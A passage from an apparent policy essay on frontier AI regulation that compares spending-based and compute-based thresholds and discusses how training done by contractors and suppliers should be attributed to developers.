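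Part of their case is that a count of operations is a poor measure of ability. In September 2024, shortly before the governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, along with a much smaller version, o1-mini. The small model beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. Counting also raises questions with no obvious answer, such as whether to include failed runs, or the computation of a model that goes on learning after its release. And some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might let a spy steal a valuable algorithm, or combine two models that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

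A company also changes more slowly than its models do. Under their approach, a covered developer would report at regular intervals on what it had found in anything it was training or using, so nobody would have to decide when a modified model became a new one. This would simplify reporting on agentic training. Alder could declare all the training it had done, ordered or received in a quarter, and SpaceX would not need to work out which of Cursor's runs had contributed to which version of Grok. But the regulator would no longer learn which training had gone into which model. If the law allowed tools and forbade agents, an inspector would still need to know that about the model on sale.

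#### The critics

The main objections concern thresholds in general and weren't written in reply to Ball and Ramakrishnan. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which appeared a month earlier, warns that thresholds based on a company's properties may cover huge established firms that are only exploring AI. This is a good objection to a revenue test but a weaker one to a test of AI spending, since an oil company trying out chatbots won't spend $1 billion developing them. The California report regards training computation as the most attractive measure of cost, because developers can estimate it in advance and data centre operators may be able to verify it, though it opposes using computation alone.

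Maldonado would keep the focus on models but define the frontier by dangerous capabilities and update the definition regularly. Ball and Ramakrishnan had already argued against using such capabilities as a trigger. Researchers still disagree about how to measure them, they argued, and a developer whose duties began when it found one would have a reason not to look. Their argument seems strong against using capabilities to decide who must report, but it is weaker against using them to decide what happens after the report.

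Dangerous abilities could spread to companies well below the spending threshold. This may be the most serious problem, and Ball and Ramakrishnan raise it themselves, admitting that they have no very good answer for systems behind the frontier. The problem is already visible on a small scale with agents. A firm that downloads a strong open model and trains it on recordings may spend less in a year than a large developer spends in an hour.

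#### Whether the attribution problem goes away

A spending test handles outsourcing better than a count of operations because whatever Alder pays Birch counts as Alder's own spending, as it does under the FRONTIER bill.

A rule based on a company's spending still has to define the company. Suppose Alder spends $700 million and its subsidiary spends $400 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text covers "an individual or entity" that spends more than $1 billion and has no clause on affiliates, so it might cover neither. They anticipate that developers might split their spending this way, and reply that the law has tools for it, such as piercing the corporate veil, the "integrated enterprise" test in labour law and common control tests in banking. They add that bad-faith evasion would be easy to spot with so few companies at the frontier. Their reply is persuasive about shell companies, but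 it doesn't help much with Alder's honest contract with an independent Birch, because there is no bad faith to spot and no common owner.

The sample text could also cover companies that people don't usually think of as AI developers, because it counts "any activity intended to develop or train" advanced general-purpose models. At June's rate of revenue, Mercor would pay its contractors about $1.3 billion a year, roughly $1.2 billion of it for work sold to model developers. Read literally, the text might make Mercor a frontier developer, even if it never trained a model of its own. Ball and Ramakrishnan present the wording only as an illustration, and a drafter could exclude suppliers, but excluding or including them is a decision about attribution.

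An industry body with legal force over AI companies would face the same decision. Lawfare describes the idea as under active consideration in the executive branch. The body's rules would bind all frontier developers, and someone would have to decide whether a contractor that trains for one of them was a member.

Even once Alder is covered, a duty to disclose "its" training leaves out Birch's unless a rule attributes Birch's training to Alder. Company-based regulation therefore moves much of the attribution problem from the threshold to the contents of the declaration, where mistakes are easier to fix because a company that is already reporting can correct an entry. A spending trigger could determine which companies file full declarations, and the four links could determine what goes into them. The independent firm in the sixth case would still need to file the one-page form, since under a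 spending trigger alone it would file nothing until Alder bought it.
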